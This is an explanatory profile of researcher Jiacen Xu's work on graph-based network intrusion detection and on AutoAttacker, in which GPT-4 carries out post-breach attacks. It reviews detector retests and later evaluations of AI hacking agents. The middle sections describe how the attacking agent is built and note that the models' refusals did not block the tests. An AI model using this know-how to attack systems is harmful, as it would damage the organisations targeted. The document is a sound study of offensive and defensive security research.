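# Jiacen Xu's research on network intrusion detection and cyberattacks driven by language models

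## Who is Jiacen Xu, and what does the public record show?

Jiacen Xu is a computer security researcher who did doctoral work at the University of California, Irvine, under Zhou Li. Xu has worked on software that spots intruders in an organisation's network and, since about 2023, on intrusions that a large language model (LLM) carries out. An LLM is trained on text and produces text, including code and computer commands.

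Two of Xu's papers matter most for AI risk. *AutoAttacker* (Xu, Stokes and colleagues, 2024) presents a system in which an LLM runs the post-breach stage of an attack, after the intruder has gained a first foothold in a network. Xu is first author, and five of the eight authors worked at Microsoft. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measures how far an attacker with a small computing budget could improve a hacking agent. An agent is an LLM that uses tools in a loop, seeing the result of each action before it takes the next. That study came from Peter Henderson's group at Princeton University, and Xu is third of its six authors. In computer science the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it, so *AutoAttacker* is the better guide to what Xu does.

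### Career

Most public information about Xu's career comes from Xu's personal website, last updated on 9 September 2024. Xu earned a bachelor's and a master's degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, probably in 2017 and 2020, the years Xu received awards as an outstanding undergraduate and an outstanding graduate. In September 2024 Xu was a fifth-year doctoral candidate at Irvine, so the doctorate began around the autumn of 2020. Xu also held six shorter posts before and during the doctorate.

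| Dates | Post | Mentors | Papers with those mentors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June–September 2018 | Research intern, Platina Systems, Santa Clara | Sharad Mehrotra, Ramana Gopal | None on Xu's site |
| March 2019–February 2020 | Research intern, University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign | Bo Li | Adversarial robustness; data valuation |
| September 2020–June 2021 | Visitor, Fudan University | Zhe Zhou | Point-cloud segmentation |
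| July–October 2021 | Research assistant, Chinese University of Hong Kong | Kehuan Zhang | HOMESPY; ProGrapher |
| June–September 2023 | Research intern, Microsoft Research, Redmond | Jay Stokes, Geoff McDonald, David Marshall, Siyue Wang, Adith Swaminathan | *AutoAttacker* |
| June–September 2024 | Research intern, IBM Research, Yorktown Heights | Kapil Singh, Sunil Manandhar | None on Xu's site |

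All five of Xu's mentors during the summer 2023 internship at Microsoft co-wrote *AutoAttacker*, which appeared the following March and has no other Microsoft authors, so the paper almost certainly grew out of that internship. The blank in the IBM row means little, because Xu last edited the site in the month the IBM internship ended.

In 2023 the organisers of two large security conferences, NDSS and USENIX Security, nominated Xu to the committees that check whether the code and data behind accepted papers work, a usual form of service for doctoral students in the field. Xu gave an invited talk to IBM Research in November 2023 on detecting attacks with graphs, and another at Irvine's security seminar in May 2024.

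### Where Xu works now

Xu's current job is unconfirmed. In September 2024, Xu was looking for a job. In March 2025, *Entente* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) listed Irvine as the only affiliation for all four authors. Two months later, the Princeton paper listed Xu under both Microsoft and Irvine.

The Microsoft affiliation probably reflects a new job rather than the earlier internship. *AutoAttacker* is the paper most likely to have come from that internship, and it lists Xu only under Irvine. A second internship could also explain the Microsoft affiliation, and no later statement from Xu or Microsoft has surfaced to settle the question.

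No record of a finished dissertation has turned up either. Xu's entry on the bibliography site csauthors.net has a category for doctoral theses and lists none, but it stops in 2024, when Xu was still a student. The site's entry for Xu's supervisor, Zhou Li, runs to September 2025 and includes a July 2025 paper on using LLMs to detect intrusions on individual machines. That topic is close to Xu's subject, but the entry doesn't list co-authors.

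The csauthors.net entry for Xu also probably overstates the number of papers. It lists at least 16 between 2018 and 2024, but three of them (two on circuit board layout and one on radar) are missing from Xu's site and seem to be by other people with the same name. Another three appear to be early versions of papers also listed under their final titles. That leaves about ten distinct papers.

### Early papers

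Before turning to networks, Xu worked mostly on the weaknesses of machine-learning models. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a model to make errors. Xu is listed fifth of seven authors, with Shanghai Jiao Tong University as his affiliation. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the work in 2021.

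An attacker may want one alteration that fools several models at once. The common recipe averages the attack's loss over the models, which lets success against easy targets hide failure against a hard one. Wang and colleagues went after the worst case. Write δ for the alteration, K for the number of models and Fᵢ(δ) for the attack's loss on model i, which is low when the attack works. They solve

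min over δ, max over w: Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(δ) − (γ/2)‖w − 1/K‖²

where the weights wᵢ are non-negative and sum to one. The inner step moves weight towards the models that resist most. The constant γ sets how far it may go: near zero the formula gives the pure worst case, and when γ is very large it gives back the plain average. The algorithm takes one step on δ, then one on w, and repeats. The same formula also covers one alteration that must work on many images, or on one image under rotation and changes of lighting. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the method improved on the standard attack by 17.48%, 35.21% and 9.39% on average in three attack tasks. The final weights are useful in themselves, since a large weight marks a model that is hard to fool.

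The other paper from the Illinois period, *Scalability vs. Utility* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019), is about data valuation, which means scoring how much each training example contributes to a model. Xu is one of three authors, out of nine, marked as equal contributors. The paper appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2021. The simplest score is leave-one-out, which means training the model again without the example and measuring how much accuracy drops. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, instead averages the example's contribution over every possible subset of the other examples. This captures more of the example's effect, but N examples have on the order of 2ᴺ subsets, and each subset requires training a new model. Wu and colleagues found that, for simple models, sampling methods could handle about a thousand examples in a reasonable time, but not more.

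Their shortcut replaces the real model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item by looking at the K training examples most like it. Computing exact Shapley scores for all N examples then takes time proportional to only N log N for each test item. On tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, the shortcut was about as useful as existing methods and often orders of magnitude faster. Wu and colleagues also proved why leave-one-out does badly here. Removing an example that is not among the K nearest changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives all such examples a score of zero and, unlike the Shapley score, cannot rank them.

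Xu's first paper as lead author returned to adversarial examples. A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space, like those produced by a laser scanner on a car, and a segmentation model labels each point as something such as ground, building, car or tree. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) pointed out that self-driving systems relied on these models although nobody had analysed their robustness systematically, and compared how the models behave under attack. Csauthors.net credits both Xu and Li with a 2021 preprint, *Attacking Point Cloud Segmentation with Color-only Perturbation*, whose title describes an attack that changes only the colours of the points. The full study was published in June 2023 at DSN, a conference on dependable systems.

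Two other papers from 2023 are less closely related to Xu's later work. Maestro is a platform that teaches AI robustness through a game, and Xu is the second of its seven authors. In 2022, Xu assisted with a project course on adversarial machine learning at Irvine under Sameer Singh, a co-author of Maestro. HOMESPY, on which Xu is the fourth of seven authors, studies eavesdropping on the infrared signals of smart-TV remote controls.

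### Detection and attack

Xu's site lists the research interests "Large Language Model-driven Security Applications and Graph Security Analysis", which fit the work since 2023 well. The graph security analysis is the work on detection. The LLM applications Xu has published so far concern attack, although that description would also cover defence.

The graph is a map of a network in which each machine is a point and each communication between two machines is a line. A detector learns what the map normally looks like and flags deviations. In *The Road Towards Accurate, Scalable and Robust Graph-based Security Analytics*, a talk about this line of research, Li (2024) named two detectors from the Irvine laboratory Li leads: Argus, which assesses single connections, and ProGrapher, which reconstructs an attack from part of the graph. Xu is the second of five authors on the ProGrapher paper. *Entente*,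 with Xu as first author, extends the approach to several organisations that cannot pool their records.

These detectors mostly look for lateral movement, the use of one compromised machine to gain access to others in the same network. Xu and colleagues illustrate it in *Entente* with an attack from a public research dataset. The intruder connects to one machine and downloads an attack tool there, moves from it to two more machines, and then spreads to others. Each step may look like ordinary administration when each machine is examined alone, but a graph records the path across machines, which reveals the intruder.

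Xu's detection and attack research both cover the post-breach stage, which includes lateral movement. By early 2024, researchers had shown that LLMs could help with the early stages of an attack by writing phishing emails or malware. The later steps still needed a person, because each command depends on what the last one revealed about the victim's network. In *AutoAttacker*, Xu and colleagues set out to automate these later steps.

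They also had a defensive reason. A penetration test is an authorised attack on an organisation's own systems to find weaknesses, and human experts still ran most of these tests by hand. An automated attacker would let a small team run more tests and let defenders study new attacks before criminals used them. The argument is reasonable, but the same system would be just as useful to a criminal.

Researchers often test hacking agents on capture the flag (CTF) exercises, which are smaller than penetration tests. The player receives a task description and usually some files, and solves the task by finding a hidden piece of text, the flag. A flag is either right or wrong, so a program can score any number of attempts. The agents in the Princeton study worked on CTF tasks. The LLM proposes an action, and the surrounding software, called the scaffolding, carries it out and adds the outcome to the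 agent's memory. This repeats until the agent finds the flag or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The scaffolding provides the model's tools, memory and way of working. Wei and colleagues stress that an attacker can improve it without changing the model.

The two papers therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. In *AutoAttacker*, Xu and colleagues called CTF tasks synthetic and quite different from real attacks, so they built a simulated company network. The Princeton study used tasks that are less realistic but easy to repeat and score. Neither involved an attack on a real organisation, and the LLMs in both are old by the standards of late 2026.

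### Whose views

Xu seems to have written nothing about AI risk as a sole author. The posts on Xu's blog, c0ldstudy, announce papers or record what Xu was learning, including a course on writing ChatGPT prompts and the steps for running an open LLM on a server. No interview with Xu on AI risk has surfaced. Any opinion on the subject under Xu's name therefore comes from a co-authored paper and belongs to all of its authors.

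Shared authorship matters most for the broad claims. *AutoAttacker* warns that LLMs may turn attacks on organisations "from rare, expert-led events to frequent, automated operations", but it has eight authors, five of them employees of a company that sells security products. The Princeton paper contains a more political argument, that evaluators should test what an attacker could turn a model into as well as the model as released, and it ties this to American liability law and a vetoed Californian bill. Xu is a co-author, but two Princeton researchers share first authorship and Henderson is the last author, so the paper is weak evidence of what Xu in particular thinks about regulation.

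## How did Xu's doctoral work try to detect intruders, and does it hold up?

Argus, an intrusion detector that Xu built with Xiaokui Shu and Zhou Li, scored far higher than its predecessors in 2024. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (July 2026), Larroche, of the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, retested Argus on the same two datasets. With fewer harmless records left out and narrower labels, Argus lost most of its accuracy. Two rival detectors also did worse than their creators had reported, so much of the fault lies with how researchers in this field had been testing their systems.

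### From logs to alarms

The graph comes from an organisation's logs, which record which machine contacted which and which account logged on where. Each entry supplies two nodes and the connection between them, sometimes with details such as how often the two machines communicated or how much data they exchanged. A single graph covering months of logs would hide the timing, so most newer detectors build a series of snapshots, each covering a fixed period such as an hour. The detector can then treat a log-on as normal on a weekday afternoon but odd on a Saturday night.

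In *Entente*, Xu and colleagues describe the steps that these detectors share. An encoder, usually a graph neural network, turns each machine in a snapshot into a list of numbers that summarises the machine and its neighbours. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, runs through the snapshots in order and adjusts the numbers in light of the past. A decoder then takes the lists for two machines, zᵤ and zᵥ, and estimates how likely a connection between them is. The simplest decoder computes

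p(u, v) = σ(zᵤ · zᵥ)

where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and σ squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

Researchers train the model on logs from a period they believe was free of attacks. Because these logs contain no known attacks to learn from, the training program generates random fake connections, and the model learns to give these a low probability and real connections a high one. After training, the detector raises an alarm when the model gives a connection a low probability.

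A rule that raised an alert whenever someone used a remote-management tool would overwhelm defenders with false alarms, because administrators use the same tools as intruders. Learned detectors have the same problem to a lesser degree, because staff also do many rare but harmless things.

Researchers mostly test these detectors on two public datasets. Los Alamos National Laboratory released the first, LANL, in 2015. It holds 58 days of records from the laboratory's own network of about 16,000 machines, including a break-in by a red team (people who play the attacker by agreement). Almost all the labelled malicious log-ons come from one machine. DARPA, the American defence research agency, released the second, OpTC, in 2020. It covers nine days on a simulated company network of 1,000 workstations, with a staged attack on each of the last three days. DARPA published a written account of the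 attacks but did not label individual events, so each research team has had to decide which events to call malicious.

Xu also worked on detecting intruders inside individual machines. *ProGraPher* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses records of events such as a process opening a file or a network connection. It cuts the records into overlapping snapshots, compresses each one into a list of numbers, and predicts the next list from the ones before it. A snapshot that differs too much from its prediction triggers an alarm. The system then ranks the snapshot's contents by how suspicious they are, which cut analysts' work by more than half. On logs from a commercial security product, it reached an AUC of 94.3%, against 54.2% for an earlier system, Unicorn. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random malicious item above a random benign one, so guessing gets 50%.

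### How Argus works

In *Understanding and Bridging the Gap Between Unsupervised Network Representation Learning and Security*, Xu, Shu and Li (2024) argued that earlier detectors were too generic. The detectors' designers had taken methods for predicting links in any kind of graph and assumed that any link the model predicted poorly was an attack. They also ignored most of the detail in the logs, and some treated a long period as one unchanging graph.

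Argus first cuts the logs into windows of one hour for LANL and six minutes for OpTC. Its encoder is a message-passing neural network, in which each machine collects messages from its neighbours. These messages can include details of the connection, so the model can represent two connections between the same machines differently. A recurrent network then links the windows.

The training objective is the most distinctive part. Xu and colleagues trained Argus for high average precision (AP) instead of overall accuracy. To compute AP, one sorts all events from most to least suspicious and lowers the alarm threshold step by step:

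AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁)Pₙ

Here Rₙ is the recall at step n, meaning the share of malicious events caught so far, and Pₙ is the precision, the share of alarms so far that are real. Suppose the detector ranks 1,000 of a million benign events above the only malicious one. The AUC is 99.9%, but the AP is only 0.1%, because an analyst would have to clear 1,000 false alarms before reaching the real one. Training for AP pushes the model to get the top of the list right, which is the part an analyst will read.

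Argus also has a decoder that looks for groups of suspicious connections. An intruder who controls one machine usually tries to reach several others from it, so malicious connections tend to cluster, while unusual but harmless ones are scattered across the network. Xu and colleagues built their released code on an earlier detector, Euler, and on LibAUC, a library for training models on ranking measures like AP.

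In the published results, Argus reached an average precision of 32.27% on LANL and 80.74% on OpTC, far above the 5.23% and 8.8% reported in the Euler paper.

### The 2026 retest

Attacks are extremely rare in real logs, so high precision is hard to reach. Larroche's version of the LANL data contains 369,569,626 events, of which 702 are malicious, or about one in 526,000. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise about 370,000 false alarms on this data, more than 6,000 a day. Even if it caught all 702 malicious events, only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0002%.

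Larroche ran Argus, Euler and an older detector called Pikachu ten times each, using the settings that had worked best in the original papers. The table gives the originally reported figure first and the retest figure second, in percent.

| Dataset and measure | Pikachu | Euler | Argus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LANL, AUC | 94 → 78.28 | 99.12 → 97.97 | 99.83 → 98.44 |
| LANL, AP | none → 0.00 | 5.23 → 0.02 | 32.27 → 0.09 |
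| OpTC, AUC, all malicious events | 99 → 86.02 | 88.8 → 84.31 | 99.7 → 79.75 |
| OpTC, AP, all malicious events | none → 0.52 | 8.8 → 0.51 | 80.74 → 3.36 |
| OpTC, AUC, lateral movement only | none → 50.74 | none → 52.90 | none → 43.23 |
| OpTC, AP, lateral movement only | none → 0.01 | none → 0.00 | none → 0.01 |

On LANL, Argus still ranked first and its AUC hardly changed. But LANL has so many benign events that an AUC of 98.44% means the average malicious event ranks behind more than five million of them. The AP of 0.09% is several hundred times what random guessing would achieve, though it is still far too low for a security team to rely on.

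Much of the drop on LANL probably comes from events that Xu, Shu and Li had filtered out. They kept only log-ons that used NTLM, one of several protocols by which Windows machines check a user's identity. The red team happened to use NTLM, so the filter removed harmless events without removing any attacks. A real defender could not know in advance which protocol an intruder would use. The original test also covered only the first 14 of the 58 days.

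Merging events causes a subtler problem. For both Argus and Euler, the original researchers combined all events between the same two machines in the same time window into one test item. The window's length then affects the number of items and the share that are malicious, so a detector's score can change even if the detector gets no better. When Larroche varied the window length, AP followed different trends for merged items and the original events.

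The labels used for OpTC were too broad. Earlier teams commonly labelled all traffic leaving a compromised machine as malicious, which gives about 25,000 malicious connections. Xu, Shu and Li did not specify their rule, but they counted 21,731, close to the totals for Pikachu and Euler, whose creators labelled the data this way. Larroche checked the logs by hand against DARPA's account of the attacks and found 1,359 malicious connections, only 249 of them related to lateral movement. With the broad labels, attacks look more common than they are, and a detector gets credit for flagging harmless traffic from a compromised machine.

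Argus did worse than guessing on lateral movement alone, with an AUC below 50% on OpTC. Larroche concluded that Argus did no better than its two rivals on this dataset. That seems slightly harsh, because its AP for all malicious events was more than six times theirs. Argus may be picking up noisier activity such as network scanning, which is easier to detect than lateral movement.

The exact figures deserve some caution because the original researchers chose their settings for differently prepared data, and new settings might recover some of the lost accuracy. Larroche has also built a competing detector. Larroche had already run the Argus code on another version of the data in the paper that introduced this detector, *Designing a Reliable Lateral Movement Detector Using a Graph Foundation Model* (2025). Argus got an AP of 0.65% on LANL and 2.40% on OpTC, so the collapse does not depend on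 the details of the 2026 method.

According to the earlier study, analysts who checked the ten connections that Argus ranked as most suspicious in every six-minute window of OpTC would have made up to 2,400 checks a day and caught 2.7% of the lateral movement. Larroche pointed out that catching a few steps can be enough to expose a whole intrusion. This is a good defence of low recall, but few organisations could carry out so many checks.

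Other researchers have had similar trouble with this family of detectors. In *Replication* (2025), Bouček and Husák roughly matched the published AUC figures for Pikachu and Euler on LANL. On OpTC, however, they got 77.6% for Pikachu, compared with the published 99%, and 65.4% for Euler, compared with 88.2%. They did not test Argus.

Xu, Shu and Li do not appear to have replied to Larroche. The closest they came to a defence was earlier, in *Entente*, where Xu and colleagues gave reasons for weak results on LANL. They wrote that the labels are coarse, that nobody tracked what the red team did after each labelled log-on, and that the supposedly clean training period may contain attacks. Some apparent false alarms could therefore be real attacks. But an AP of 0.09% corresponds to roughly 1,100 alarms for each labelled attack, and unlabelled activity by one red team is unlikely to explain most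 of them.

### Sharing a detector without sharing logs

Privacy laws can prevent organisations, or branches of one organisation, from pooling their logs. Xu and colleagues therefore used federated learning in *Entente*. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own logs and sends only the model's parameters to a central server, which combines them into a shared model and sends it back for another round of training. Entente adds this process to existing detectors, and the team tested it with Euler and another detector, Jbeil.

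Simple averaging works badly when the participants' networks differ greatly in size and shape. The server therefore gives some participants more weight than others, though it knows nothing about their networks except the total number of machines. From that number it generates an artificial reference graph, using a standard recipe in which new nodes tend to attach to nodes that already have many connections. Each participant compares its own graph with the reference by looking at the pattern of connections around each node, and the degree of overlap sets its starting weight. The server then adjusts the weight of participant k in every round:

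rₖ = 0.8Jₖ + 0.2SₖDₖ

Jₖ is the overlap with the reference graph. Sₖ measures how closely the new parameters point in the same direction as those of the previous shared model, and Dₖ is the distance between the participant's model and that shared model, capped at 5.

The reference graph matches the real network only in its number of nodes, so it is not obvious why this should work. The evidence for it is empirical. On OpTC, the adaptive weighting raised AP by an average of 7.8 percentage points.

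The server also has to guard against a participant under an attacker's control, who could send a distorted update to make the shared model overlook an attack. It shrinks any update that exceeds a size limit M:

new model = old model + (1/K) Σₖ rₖΔₖ / max(1, ‖Δₖ‖/M)

where K is the number of participants and Δₖ is the change that participant k proposes. To test the limit, Xu and colleagues simulated an attacker who slipped planned malicious connections into the training data and multiplied the resulting update by up to 100. On LANL, 9.3% of malicious connections escaped detection with the limit in place. Without it, as many as 40.6% escaped, and the strongest attack made training fail altogether. The limit helped on OpTC too, although between 13% and 18% of malicious connections still got through.

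Entente performed best on OpTC. With Euler as the detector and three participants, it reached an AP of 83.3%, compared with 65.7% for simple averaging and 70.0% for a single model trained on all the logs. Xu and colleagues suggest that information from distant parts of a network can act as noise, which would explain how Entente beat the model trained on all the logs. AP fell to 1.0% when the team left out connections between participants, though each participant's firewall normally records these.

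The LANL results are much weaker. With Euler and three to five participants, AP stayed below 1% for every method, including the model trained on all the logs, which Xu and colleagues acknowledged was "far from ideal". They had also encountered the field's reproducibility problem more than a year before Larroche's retest, when they tried to reproduce the 5.23% that Euler's creators reported and got 0.89%.

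Entente's AP on LANL with Jbeil was between 81% and 89%, but these figures do not measure attack detection. They measure how well it detected made-up connections, which are far easier to find than a real intruder. When Bouček and Husák tested Jbeil itself on LANL, its precision was at most 0.05%, compared with a published figure of about 98%.

These experiments also differ from real use. Xu and colleagues created the participants by splitting a single network's logs into clusters, rather than using separate organisations, and ran them all on one computer.

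Larroche did not test Entente, so we can only infer how it would do under the stricter rules. Its OpTC score would probably fall sharply. The data in *Entente* have 814 nodes and 21,784 malicious events, and Larroche lists 814 and 21,731 for Argus. The close match suggests that Xu's team reused the earlier data preparation and its broad labels. Entente's lead over other ways of combining the participants' models may hold up better, since Xu's team tested every method on the same data. But that lead is uncertain too, because the ranking of detectors by AUC on OpTC changed when Larroche tightened the labels.

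## What did AutoAttacker show about automating attacks?

In *AutoAttacker*, published in March 2024, Xu and colleagues tested whether an LLM could do the work that intruders still did by hand after breaching a network. GPT-4 succeeded in 41 of 42 runs on a small network where the team had turned off the antivirus software. The team also gave GPT-4 fairly full instructions for each task, so the result is better evidence that it could carry out an attack than that it could devise one.

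Xu wrote the paper with Zhou Li and Xuesong Bai at Irvine and the five mentors from the 2023 Microsoft internship.

### How the system works

The team first tried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with no special software around them. The answers were too wordy to turn reliably into a single command, and the models lost track of which program they were working in. A mistyped file path makes a command fail, and one failed step can stop the whole attack. If an attack had ten steps that each worked 90% of the time, and no step could be retried, it would succeed only about 35% of the time.

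Xu and colleagues describe an attack as a task with two parts, the environment and the objective, and a solution as a chain

c₀, a₀, c₁, a₁, …, cₙ, aₙ

where each c is a summary of the situation and each a is the action taken in response. The objective has to leave a trace that a program can check, such as a file planted on a particular server.

Four components produce this chain. The summarizer condenses everything that has happened so far into a short description, because the version of GPT-4 they used could take in only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The planner reads the description and the objective and proposes an action, along with a short statement of its purpose. The experience manager stores actions that worked in earlier tasks. It turns the purpose of the new action into a list of numbers x, does the same for each stored action y, and finds the three with the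 highest similarity

sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖‖y‖)

which is larger when the two lists point in more similar directions. The navigator then has the LLM choose between the planner's proposal and the three stored actions, and carries out the winner. The outcome goes back to the summarizer, and the next round begins.

The models' built-in refusals did not prevent the tests.

### The results

The test network consisted of virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. One belonged to the attacker, two ran Linux, and several ran Windows under a domain controller, the server that manages an organisation's accounts. The network had no internet access.

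The team chose 14 tasks from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. Five were basic, such as writing a file or gaining administrator rights. The other nine were more complex, and included a ransomware attack and lateral movement to the domain controller using a stolen password hash (the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password). For tasks that follow a break-in, the attacker started with control of one machine. The team ran each model three times on each task, with at most 30 rounds per run.

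GPT-4 succeeded in 41 of 42 runs at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's answers least random. It succeeded in 39 at each of two higher temperatures, where it was more likely to try its own approaches instead of following instructions. GPT-3.5 succeeded in 6 of 42 runs at temperature 0. It often lost track of where it was and could not tell when it had finished. Two versions of Llama 2, Meta's open model, failed every task, mostly because they lacked knowledge of the attack tools and did not follow the required answer format.

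AutoAttacker claims a perfect score for GPT-4 at temperature 0, but its results table shows one failed run, in an attack on a well-known flaw in the logging software Log4j. That mistake hardly matters compared with the small number of runs. Each task was run only three times, and a system that succeeds half the time would still pass all three runs one time in eight.

Still, AutoAttacker clearly improved on the systems Xu and colleagues compared it with. PentestGPT had solved 4 of 10 exercises, with a person passing messages between the model and the target. Another system covered only one kind of attack, gaining higher privileges on a single machine, and failed about half its test cases without hints.

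### How much help GPT-4 had

All 41 successes came with what Xu and colleagues call a detailed objective, which in at least one task named the tool that GPT-4 should use. An abstract objective states the goal with much less guidance. To find out how much the detailed objective and the other components contributed, the team repeated the ransomware task with parts of the system removed.

| Objective | Experience manager | Summarizer | Successful runs | Average rounds |
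| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract | On | On | 3 of 3 | 7 |
| Abstract | Off | On | 0 of 3 | – |
| Abstract | On | Off | 1 of 3 | 10 |
| Detailed | Off | On | 3 of 3 | 15 |
| Detailed | Off | Off | 2 of 3 | 15 |

GPT-4 failed every time when it was given an abstract objective and no stored experience. Stored experience fixed this, but the researchers had chosen which simpler tasks the system should practise first. Either way, a person who understood the attack had already done part of the planning.

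Stored experience also cut the ransomware attack to 7 interactions with the LLM and $1.70 in fees, from 17 interactions and $4.04 for a detailed objective without experience. But the system had to complete seven other tasks first, which took about 40 interactions and $8.23. Someone who wanted only the ransomware attack would save money from the fourth run onwards. Two of the seven tasks are complex attacks that a tester might want anyway, but running all three complex attacks once still costs more with reuse ($9.93, including the basic tasks) than without it ($9.30). Reuse saves money when the same attacks are repeated, as they would be in regular penetration testing or by a criminal with many victims.

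Xu and colleagues acknowledged the other limits. The machines had known weaknesses and no antivirus protection, and security products generally detect and block the toolkit that AutoAttacker relied on. The 14 tasks cover only a small part of the catalogue, which listed 201 techniques at the time. The experiments therefore did not show whether an LLM could find its own way through a larger network or get past working defences.

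### Larger and better-protected networks

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic used a system called Incalmo to attack larger networks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an early version fully compromised five of ten test networks and partly compromised four more. One of the test networks was modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax.

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, later expanded the test to 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines. They first tested existing systems, most of which have the LLM write each command itself, as AutoAttacker does. The best of these, using Claude Sonnet 4, a much newer model than GPT-4, reached a critical machine or file in only 3 of the 40 networks. In a closer study of some of the networks, 47% to 90% of this system's actions were irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network, and many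 of the relevant ones contained errors.

Incalmo instead has the LLM choose among five broad kinds of task, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine. Conventional programs then work out and run the commands. With Incalmo, Sonnet 4 succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Without the broad tasks, none of ten LLMs succeeded in any of the ten networks tested.

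Success here meant capturing at least one target in at least one of five attempts, and Incalmo captured every target in only nine networks. The networks had no active defenders, and every weakness was already publicly known. Singer and colleagues did not test AutoAttacker, but their results suggest that AutoAttacker's score was near-perfect in large part because its tasks were short and came with detailed instructions.

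By late 2026, models needed far less help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests them on simulated company networks. An attack on one of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

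The Last Ones is weakly defended, and its designers built in a route for the attacker to find. The institute's next big test, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no such route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

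The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions may not do the same. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network also had no security team watching it, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking, "Critical", includes the ability to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". In 2024, GPT-4 without stored experience could not complete even AutoAttacker's ransomware task from an abstract objective. The institute believes its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at the Critical level. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings could be right, because the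 two tests used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

### Attacks on real organisations

Xu and colleagues predicted that LLMs would make attacks more frequent and faster. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as of September 2026, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

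That had changed by 24 November, when Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software that runs an LLM as a hacking agent. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that one such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission in October, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

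The NCSC's account matches the forecast on speed, scale and cost. It also shows that the attackers relied little on new techniques. They exploited familiar weaknesses, their tools let them do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't do before, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what they did. This is closer to the attacks in *AutoAttacker*, which used known techniques against poorly protected machines, than to the break-ins at Zero Energy.

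None of this means that AutoAttacker was a cause of the attacks. It was not among the six programs the NCSC named. The forecast was also fairly easy to fulfill, since Xu and colleagues gave no date or size for the increase.

### Does automation favour the attacker?

Xu and colleagues also predicted that automation would favour attackers, because an attacker needs an LLM only for the short period after a break-in, while a defender has to keep similar models running all the time to catch a rare attack. Companies might then have to redesign their networks to be much more secure, which would raise costs and lower productivity.

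This assumes that defenders would use an LLM to monitor everything. They could instead run a cheap detector over all their logs and pass only its alarms to an LLM, although detectors like Argus produce many alarms. They could also attack their own networks from time to time and fix what they find, which, like a real attack, doesn't require running an LLM continuously. Attackers also have to pay for their failed attempts. Nobody seems to have measured the costs on both sides, so the size of the imbalance that Xu and colleagues describe is unknown.

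Singer and colleagues, by contrast, expect automated attack systems to help defenders more than attackers, because earlier tools useful to both sides, such as programs that search for software bugs, have often done so. That history is relevant, but the benefit depends on defenders acting in time on what they find. Singer was less sure when speaking to Cybersecurity Dive, noting that many defences rely on human operators and might not keep up with attacks at machine speed.

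Some evidence supports the optimistic side. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says AI lets developers find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Horne still expected attacks to increase, because organisations had tolerated weaknesses for so long.

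Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, agrees with Xu and colleagues that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term, but for different reasons. Martin reports Chismon's argument that attacks suit automated tools because it is clear when they succeed, which is often not true of defensive work. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a bad defensive action can shut down the system it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve defensive actions.

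Chismon's version is more convincing because it would hold even if LLMs cost nothing to run. It also fits the design of AutoAttacker, which required every task to have an outcome that a program could check. It would be much harder to write such a check for "keep this company safe without disrupting its work". The imbalance may shrink if researchers make automated defence safe, which Chismon regards as an unsolved problem.

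### Publication and defence

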